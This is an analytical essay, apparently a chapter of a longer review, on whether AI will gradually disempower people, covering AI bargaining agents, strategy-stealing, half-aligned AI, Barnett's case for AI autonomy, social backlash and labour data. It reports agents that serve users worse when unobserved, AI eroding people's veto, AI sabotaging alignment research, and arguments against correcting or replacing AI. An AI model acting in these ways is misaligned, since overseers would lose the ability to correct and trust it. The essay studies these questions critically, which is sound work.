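Decisions could be handed to many AIs rather than one. Davidson suggests that many problems with overseeing an AI-run state would go away if each person had an AI that actively represented their political interests. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) describes in detail what such representatives might do. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

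Krier starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects personal AI agents to remove most of these transaction costs. Each agent would be a fiduciary, with a duty to put its client's interests first. It would learn, for example, how much its client minds loud music on a Sunday, and bargain with millions of other agents accordingly.

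In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent can either pay residents for the fumes or take another route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the street has 40 households, the detour costs $6, and each household would accept 10 cents. The truck pays $4 and drives through. If one family has a child with asthma and asks for $5, the total rises to $8.90 and the truck takes the detour.

Agents could also give scattered people some bargaining power with a large company. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming a single price for a factory's extra pollution. The British research funder ARIA has since taken up the general idea. In an ARIA programme thesis, Obadia (2026) envisages AI agents as people's "faithful representatives".

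But the outcome of bargaining depends on who starts with which rights, as Krier accepts. If the truck has the right to use the street, the residents have to pay for the detour. The detour is worth $8.90 to them and costs $6, so a deal is possible. But if the family with the asthmatic child can spare only $1, the residents can raise just $4.90, and the truck drives through. Agents help people use the money and rights they already have. People who have lost their wages may have little of either, so bargaining through agents doesn't by itself answer the pessimists.

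Krier would have the state enforce contracts and prevent catastrophic acts, and would leave it to democratic politics to change who starts with which rights. He would settle some community decisions by equal votes instead of money, and give people vouchers so that the poor have agents too. He concedes that a ruler can break a promise not to abuse power, because nobody stands above the ruler to enforce it. His remedies are transparency and automated auditing, which make abuse more visible but don't stop a ruler who no longer cares.

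The vouchers would have to buy good agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models traded on behalf of the company's employees for a week. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 people took part, and the 186 deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. Sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. These were small trades in one office, but a gap of more than a tenth of the price would matter a lot on a house or a salary.

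*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that rich people could use better agents to dominate poorer people, but it also expects agents to weaken online platforms' power over their users. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, the outcome depends on whether agents can work across platforms, since an agent that works only inside one company's shop can't take its client elsewhere.

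An agent's loyalty may also depend on whether its user is present. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) tested eight models in seven bargaining games, and on average every model won more for its user when the user was present. The difference was large in simple buying and selling and close to zero in several other games. This counts against handing decisions to AI, since the main attraction of doing so is that the user doesn't have to be there.

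Krier also imagines agents that pass their client's vote to trusted experts on each topic, as in liquid democracy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the results were worse than when everyone voted directly. If many people chose the same capable agent, it could hold an enormous number of votes.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

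Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Christiano argued in 2019 that people with their own aligned AI could plausibly expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If the unaligned AI gains by building data centres, each group's AI can do the same and put the profits in the group's bank account. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the unaligned AI.

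This relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unaligned AI does to shape the distant future, a human group with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people, unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need resources they can put to different uses later.

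Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers misaligned AI the most important, but several others would affect people whose AI was perfectly loyal:

- People want things besides influence. If they invest only a tenth of their resources in the long-run future and the unaligned AI invests everything, its share rises from 1% to about 9%.
- An AI that doesn't need food or clean air can threaten to release a plague, and people can't make the same threat back.
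- An AI that serves whatever Paul wants is vulnerable to anybody who can change what Paul wants.
- AI systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to merge them into a compromise and act as one, while people are still arguing about how to share power.

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation. The assumption also leaves out the option for a majority to forbid a minority's strategy instead of copying it.

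One critic objected that an obedient AI would be less competitive, because it would have to go along with its user's mistakes while rival AIs might not. Christiano replied that he meant obedience to the user's broader wishes, such as the wish to gain influence and keep control of it, as the user would understand them on reflection. Following these wishes makes the AI more competitive, but it also requires the AI to judge what its user would think after reflecting, which is closer to the more demanding meaning of alignment.

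Even if the assumption holds, people can only keep roughly the share of the world's wealth they start with, whether that is a millionth or nothing.

### Why half-aligned AI might not last

Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI is mildly misaligned. The AI has to be safe enough not to seize power, but must keep failing to serve people for as long as institutions take to drift. Davidson doubts that this misalignment would last, partly because millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person.

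He thinks fairly well-aligned AI would make its successors better aligned, and AI that sabotaged alignment research would simply be a takeover risk. He also considers AI that cares only about its immediate reward and neither tries to solve alignment nor gets in the way. He thinks people would probably notice this, and their attempts to fix it might produce either properly aligned AI or AI that seeks power.

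If Davidson is right, a threat that depends on mild, lasting misalignment has little time to cause harm. Preventing takeover would deal with the worst systems, and the mild cases would mostly correct themselves. Shulman relies on the same feedback when he replies to Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align AI better.

The argument depends on research solving problems faster than new ones appear. Suppose 20% of an AI system's output serves aims its users don't share, and research halves that share in each generation. The share falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and soon hardly matters. But more capable AI does more complicated work, which is harder to check. If each generation adds 5 percentage points before research halves the total, the share falls from 20% to 12.5%, then 8.75%, and approaches 5%. These numbers are invented, but Davidson concedes that alignment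 might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, in which case a moderate level of misalignment could last.

Companies might also know how to align AI and decide not to. One of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, expects a large alignment tax, meaning the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. The freight company had a profit margin of 3%. If using well-aligned AI raised its costs by 4% of revenue, the company couldn't afford to use it unless its rivals had to use it too.

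A short period of half-alignment could also do lasting damage. Within three years, for example, governments might give AI systems property rights, or close the departments that could have replaced those systems. Better-aligned AI might later help people undo this, but people would first have to get the property back from systems with a legal right to keep it.

### Loyal advisers and shared problems

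Suppose everyone does get a loyal AI. The freight company's manager asks hers whether to keep the dispatchers, and it truthfully tells her to lay them off because her rivals have already laid off theirs. In the comments under Mowshowitz's post, one of the paper's authors argues that even fully aligned personal representatives might not solve such collective problems. The author is uncertain and says it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Governments in an arms race could each have a highly capable AI diplomat and still fail to reach a settlement. The diplomats might compete to commit to threats first, or a weaker government might fear that it would eventually lose power under a complicated deal.

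Forethought is more hopeful and thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals and hold each other to account.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a game that offers some support for that hope. Players lose money unless the group reaches a shared target, and groups succeeded significantly more often when players chose or programmed a software agent to play for them. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. The players also shared a goal, unlike rivals in an arms race.

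An AI loyal to one person can harm bystanders without malicious intent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simple simulated worlds, where an assistant helping its user could leave someone else less able to reach their goals. The amount of harm depended heavily on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants weren't always worse, so better design might help. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives a legal example of the same conflict. The right to be forgotten lets people erase information about themselves that others want to publish or find.

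### Choosing the wrong AI

Krier trusts competition to produce loyal agents. He argues that if switching providers is very easy, people will quickly identify and abandon agents that exploit them. But the Anthropic employees with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage, and people have no reason to leave a bad agent if they think it's a good one.

People might also prefer an AI representative that serves them badly. In Davidson's attempt at a pessimistic story, the market responds to what users like now, so AI that tells them hard truths loses customers even when those truths would help them in the long run. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, may make agents reluctant to challenge or reject a request. Such a representative would efficiently carry out even its client's worst ideas.

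A minority could still use truthful AI to protect their share of the world's wealth. But Davidson imagines them owning less than 1% of it, and strategy-stealing wouldn't help them if everyone else decided the future by vote.

People could also be too easily persuaded to give up power. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostile opinions, because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, and the commenter thinks a side with only 1% of the funding could produce content about as engaging as its opponents', so people who preferred pro-human content could have it. This might protect them from clever arguments for surrendering power, but it would also shield them from unwelcome truths.

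### Permanent disempowerment with a working off switch

GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, argues that being able to switch AI off at any time isn't enough to prevent permanent disempowerment. People might hand over power voluntarily, the law might lock in AI's position, or AI-driven culture might change people's values. Shutting AI down might also cost too much, those who keep a human veto might become uncompetitive, or people might never coordinate well enough to act.

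Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply. In the first year, the engineers the AI replaced could take over again within a day. After 20 years, they would have retired and nobody would understand the pumping schedules. The city could still turn off the AI, but that would leave a million people without water for a month, so no mayor would do it for anything short of a catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and tested plans for taking over. The city would have to pay for these every year and would probably never need them, so budget pressure could remove the backup staff just as competition removed the dispatchers.

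*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason to expect that even benevolent AI would weaken people's veto. Other things being equal, an AI with any goal, including human welfare, can expect to achieve less of it if people are likely to overrule the AI. It therefore has a reason to make people less inclined to intervene, which it can do without making them poorer or less healthy. In the extreme case, people keep a formal veto that they can never use. The argument is weaker for an AI that is unsure what people want, because their objections would give it useful information.

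### Barnett's moral challenge

The objections so far assume that losing control would be bad for people. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett questions whether avoiding that loss should be the main goal. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth and decisions becomes very small but people keep their rights and property and benefit from trade with AI. Like Millidge, he cites the aristocracy, but he stresses that many aristocrats prospered as their class declined.

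Barnett thinks a being's claim to freedom should depend on the kind of mind it has, not on whether that mind is biological. Parents let their children grow up, pursue their own goals and perhaps become powerful, and he sees no good reason to deny this to an AI with a sufficiently sophisticated mind. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people whom scientists have "aligned" to exist only to serve their parents. If one of these people developed a harmless wish to collect paperclips, her parents could have her brainwashed or replaced. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks it is strikingly similar to how many researchers treat AI.

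He accepts that people have far more experience with children than with AI, and would give AI systems freedoms gradually and restrict those that prove dangerous. He expects some independent AI to appear anyway, because alignment fails or because people create it on purpose. An AI loyal to a billionaire might also keep pursuing what it thinks the billionaire would have wanted after his death and, if the law allowed it, could come to control his fortune without stealing it.

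He also makes the practical argument, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, that AI systems have less reason to deceive people or rebel if they can pursue their goals legally. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that current law will probably trap humans and misaligned AI in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. It argues that legal rights for AI could help them avoid this.

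Barnett thinks the law could protect people even if AI became far stronger than all humans combined, since every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society and still relies on the law. A critic asked whether chimpanzees could have made laws that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison also leaves out that the people who enforce today's law are humans who live under it. If all humans became weak at once, they would have to rely on AI to enforce their rights.

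### Self-government and the value of AI lives

For people who value self-government, wealth doesn't make up for losing it. *The Veto Variable* describes a population that cannot use its veto as having lost its sovereignty, even if its welfare is intact. Christiano, quoted in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, raises the related concern that people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. These values can conflict. In Bales's example of humans flourishing on Earth while AI fills the rest of the galaxy, people still govern themselves but have only a tiny share of influence.

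Others doubt that an AI civilisation would contain anything of value, because its members might spend eternity calculating digits of pi or have no experiences at all. Barnett expects advanced AI to have goals as rich and varied as people's. He also argues that consciousness is widespread among animals, which suggests that it serves a function and might easily arise in AI that behaves similarly. This is fairly weak evidence, since animals also share a biology and an evolutionary history that AI lacks. But Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences, so he thinks AI could matter morally even without feeling pleasure and pain as people do.

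Christiano finds it relatively clear that he should empathise with future human generations, but much less clear when he should empathise with AI. Mowshowitz has yet to see a proposal for deliberately passing control to AI that has much chance of avoiding human extinction.

### Which disagreements are about facts

If two people could see the same future in full detail, they could settle factual disagreements such as whether the agents were loyal, whether half-alignment lasted, whether AI advisers prevented arms races, and whether AI respected people's property. Whether the AI was conscious is also a question of fact, though perhaps nobody could ever check it. They might still disagree about questions of value, such as whether comfort makes up for lost self-government or whether preferences count without feelings.

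Facts and values both affect how confident people should be before handing decisions to AI. Suppose three people score possible futures from 0 to 100. The first cares only about how well human lives go, the second also values self-government, and the third also values the lives of AI systems, whatever their goals.

| What the person values | People keep control | Aligned AI takes charge | Misaligned AI takes charge | Chance of alignment needed |
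| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human welfare | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Human welfare and self-government | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Human welfare and AI lives | 60 | 100 | 50 | 20% |

If all three put the chance of alignment at 70%, the second person refuses the handover and the others accept it. At 50%, the first refuses as well. The scores are invented and are for a handover that can't be reversed. If people could undo a bad handover early enough to raise its score from 0 to 40, the first person would need only a 33% chance of alignment to accept, and the second 67%.

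## The view that societies will push back in time

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios are implausible largely because they leave out people's resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that people will notice what AI is doing to them and fight over it, and that the fight will change how AI develops. For example, instead of leaving without protest, as they do in the pessimists' story, the freight company's 40 dispatchers might strike, sue, or find a politician who wants their votes.

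Jedlička's main complaint is that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, including the loops between economy, state and culture that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Such feedback strengthens a change, as when job losses weaken unions and weaker unions make further job losses easier. In his view, the scenarios leave out negative feedback, which dampens a change, as when job losses anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts automation. He calls this technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

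### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Jedlička also criticizes *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She contrasts decisive risks, where a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risks, where smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived destroys it. She compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

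Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a proper basic income. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to restore order together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

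This scenario ends in collapse, whereas in the usual story of gradual disempowerment institutions keep working but stop serving people. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but the world recovered from it.

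Jedlička's criticism of her is a little unfair. People in her scenario do resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it, and the riots after the blackout make things worse. She also writes that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage accumulates. So they disagree mainly about whether resistance would help.

### How people could change the course of AI

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect AI. One is that beliefs can have real effects even when they are false. Even a financially sound bank fails if enough customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people get angry at AI if they blame it for layoffs that a company made because of a bad business decision. Beliefs can also speed up AI development, for instance if a government thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence.

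People also organise around their beliefs, and their opponents organise against them. Marx's theory of class conflict gave workers' movements an ideology and gave conservatives and fascists something to mobilise against. Jedlička imagines a similar conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". The loyalists, who would probably have more money, depend on AI for their jobs or investments, while the radicals have lost work or autonomy because of it.

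Early choices can be hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. Britain set a standard width for railway tracks by law in 1846, and changing the width after a network is built means replacing tracks and trains. Choices about training data, or about whether to publish a model so that anyone can run it, might shape AI for just as long. Lock-in could protect people or harm them. A rule that only humans may be judges could become as entrenched as an automated court, so it matters a lot which comes first.

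Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has strong worker protections and relatively strict AI laws, China's government tightly controls its economy and public debate, and the United States relies heavily on voluntary standards. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at several speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. The pessimists would reply that any country that holds back will fall behind and then have to catch up.

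The last mechanism is psychological. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with AI carers might defend AI as adults. But they might also rebel against it, because people who feel their freedom is threatened often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance.

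None of these mechanisms reliably works against disempowerment, and Jedlička doesn't claim that they do. He wants scenarios to include more possible paths. His argument is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which events unfold smoothly, but it gives little support for expecting a good outcome.

### A rupture before the technology arrives

The word "singularity" usually means a point when AI advances so quickly that it transforms society. Jedlička separates the technological breakthrough from the social upheaval and argues that the upheaval could come first. He defines a social singularity as a rupture in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation alone don't qualify.

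If voters came to believe that superintelligence was two years away and elected a government that shut the largest data centres, the forecast would have helped to prevent what it predicted. But people might instead ignore the warnings, and superintelligence might arrive anyway.

Jedlička thinks nobody can predict the timing, and he cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. In Granovetter's best-known example, each of 100 people will join a riot once enough others have. One person needs no other rioters, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the first person riots alone, even though the two crowds would look almost identical in an opinion poll.

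A rupture could also leave people worse off. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or fixing a society's path permanently. A government that put down riots with automated police would learn that it didn't need human officers. If the conflict turned into a war between countries, each side would have more reason to hand decisions to AI. Jedlička also warns that although societies have escaped technological traps before, they might not escape one involving AI smarter than they are.

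### Waiting until the problem is clearer

Davidson has a different reason to expect a response in time. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment would leave time to study the problem as it unfolded. People would understand it much better than anyone does today and could use powerful AI to help. In the extreme case where everyone was losing out, everyone would have a very strong incentive to fix it. Davidson argues that AI takeovers and coups, by contrast, need attention now, because by the time they are apparent it may be too late, and powerful AI systems or people will be pushing hard for them to succeed. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

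The help from AI depends on misalignment being mild, since badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work. Even with good help, people can respond too slowly to a gradual problem. Suppose they lose a tenth of their present leverage every year and need at least half of it to pass and enforce an effective law, which gives them five years. If they take three years to recognise the trend and three more to agree on a law, they are a year too late. Their incentive to act is also strongest when they have lost nearly everything and can do the least.

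In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett, who argues for AI autonomy) examines how governments could lose the option of responding later. Economies could come to depend on AI, and AI companies could become richer and lobby harder. Better algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to hide. Governments can find a training run that needs 100,000 chips, but estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, the same result would take about 400 chips after five years, and at the fastest, it would take fewer than 30 after two.

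Some steps are nearly impossible to undo. A company can delete a dangerous model, but it can't prove to a rival country that no copies remain. Barnett sees no clear points of no return, so governments that wait for an obvious signal might get it too late. He recommends fairly cheap preparations, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor their use, which would keep restraint possible without requiring it now.

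His main concern is AI that could cause a catastrophe, but governments would need much the same monitoring to slow AI down for other reasons. If he is right, people can respond to gradual disempowerment later, but they need to prepare for it now. Lasting restraint would also have to be international, perhaps built on a US-China agreement like the one in the scenario AI 2040. He cites the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites in them despite deep distrust.

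### Why people might know and still not act

People have understood climate change for decades without stopping it. *Facing a World in extremis* describes it as invisible, gradual and abstract, which makes its urgency hard to grasp. Countries also free-ride, benefiting from others' emissions cuts without contributing. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that real progress on global problems that span generations depends on taking such barriers seriously.

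AI might be an easier problem than climate change in one respect. A dispatcher who loses her job knows it at once and can vote at the next election, while many of the people today's emissions will harm haven't been born. But acting alone could be riskier with AI, because a country that gives up advanced AI might lose a war, while one that cuts its emissions may pay more for energy.

AI developers have also continued despite their own fears. In July 2026, CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders supported pacing AI's progress. In September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected the idea two days later. The companies are still developing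 more capable models, but the executives may be sincere, since each is in the same position as the freight company, and stopping alone would mostly help competitors. In a reply to Davidson, a researcher who co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment said that the AI arms race is "burning the commons every day".

Groups that want to resist might already have lost their leverage. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. American screenwriters won rules on AI in their 2023 contract after a long strike, but the studios still needed their work. Programmers would be in a much weaker position if AI could already write the code.

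People might also never feel that they have lost anything. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment, but that culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a cultural change. Someone who has come to prefer AI companions to her friends is unlikely to boycott the company that makes the companions. This claim is hard to test, because people who feel no loss may not have suffered one.

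### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

So far, many people do seem to notice the risks. In an October 2026 poll, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI, and 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. In the same poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, though 50% said it was good for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed that month said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of those who used AI every day.

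But AI isn't most voters' main concern. In September, Boudreau (2026) reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that only 16% of voters named it as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December, but AI was still far behind the cost of living and jobs.

A few people have taken more drastic action. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes in San Francisco and London in 2025, and attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data. But much of the organised opposition in the United States is to data centres. Seven in ten Americans oppose having one built in their area, and 48% of all Americans strongly oppose it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

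In November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 47 local measures to restrict data centres. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) gives an advocacy group's count, in which 44 of the measures passed and 77% of all votes were in favour. The measures drew about 266,000 votes, an average of fewer than 6,000 each, so these were mostly decisions by small communities.

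AI was also an issue in the congressional elections that month. Super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, backed candidates friendly to the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans they supported lost. The defeated Republican senator in South Carolina had received $4.5 million in AI money, and her opponent's advertisements called her "Data Center Darline".

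Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats as AI boosters. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Republicans did badly in general and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Showing that these politicians lost because they supported AI would require comparing them with more sceptical Republicans in similar districts.

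The pushback has also met resistance. ABC7 Chicago's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) reports that Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Companies may also be able to win over some opponents with concessions. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. People who accept that offer are objecting more to their electricity bills and damage to their surroundings than to AI replacing them.

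Laws that require human decisions address replacement more directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another licensed professional makes that decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

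There is no good evidence yet that any of this has slowed the replacement of human work. The new members of Congress haven't taken their seats, and a developer who can't build a data centre in one town can try another.

Widespread restrictions could slow replacement indirectly by keeping compute scarce. In the earlier example of the carer, the price of compute halved every year, and the most she could earn fell from $10 an hour to $0.31 in five years. If restrictions reduced the yearly fall in price from 50% to 40%, she could still earn up to $0.78 an hour after five years, but her maximum would fall to $0.31 less than two years after that.

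## Evidence on whether human work is still needed

If people were becoming unnecessary to the economy, the signs should appear in wages, hiring and labour's share of income. The views differ in what they predict for these measures, and few of the predictions have dates. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose income and bargaining power, but they give no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out. Restrepo's result, in which wages hold steady while the labour share falls to near zero, applies to the long run. Matthew Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to change over decades.

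Almost all of these predictions are therefore compatible with a fairly normal labour market in 2026. Current data can still show whether AI has started to replace human workers, where, and how fast.

### The labour share

American workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure covers non-farm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, and excludes government and non-profit organisations. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, by a separate Commerce Department measure. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

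Most of the 11-point decline came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The business measure was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57% (Phillips, 2026). GDN Online attributes the long decline to causes such as weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory work overseas. AI may be adding to it now, but the labour share alone can't show that.

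In the latest figures, workers also lost ground relative to output without getting poorer, though on a very small scale. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, and people worked slightly more hours.

If machines are taking over a lot of work, productivity, or output per hour, should grow unusually fast. It has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than in the 2010s but the same as the average since 1947. The latest quarter was stronger, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

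### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign so far that AI is replacing workers comes from young people in jobs it can partly do, such as software development and customer service. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

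Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%. Companies mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay barely changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

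Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The November 2025 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), compared workers within the same companies and still found a gap of about 14%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, the researchers acknowledge that such estimates have become more sensitive to modelling choices. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high borrowing costs don't explain it very well.

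Danish records show a similar pattern, but only at small firms. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found that by late 2025, employment at companies that first used AI in 2023 had fallen about 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at similar companies that reported no AI use. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Employment at adopters fell about 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% in the rest, again through less hiring. Wages didn't change, and the affected firms employed too few people to affect the national total. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so some adopters may have been planning to hire less anyway.

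AI agents may have a larger effect than chatbots. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combined data on AI use with 34.8 million job advertisements from American public companies. It measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with total use of AI agents. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% over nine. The drop was concentrated in non-senior jobs. This evidence is indirect, since share prices move for many reasons and job advertisements don't directly measure employment. But the study found no such relationship for AI use in general once it accounted for agents, so averages that combine agents with other AI use could hide an early effect.

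The share of junior workers can fall even when the number of junior jobs does not. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements across 41 countries. They compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates elsewhere. The junior share fell at the adopters, but mainly because senior employment rose. Total employment may have grown modestly.

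### Studies that find no effect

Using the US government's monthly household survey, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among new graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

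This doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer might take a job in a café, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. Irwin and Brown (2026) similarly suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to administrative records. They used variation in employers' chatbot policies to separate the effect of chatbots from other differences between workers. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, and the results ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1% in any occupation. In later work, described in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), they concluded that AI adoption wasn't the main cause of falling early-career employment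 in Denmark. The 2025 study mostly covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which couldn't finish a day's work on their own, whereas agents now often can.

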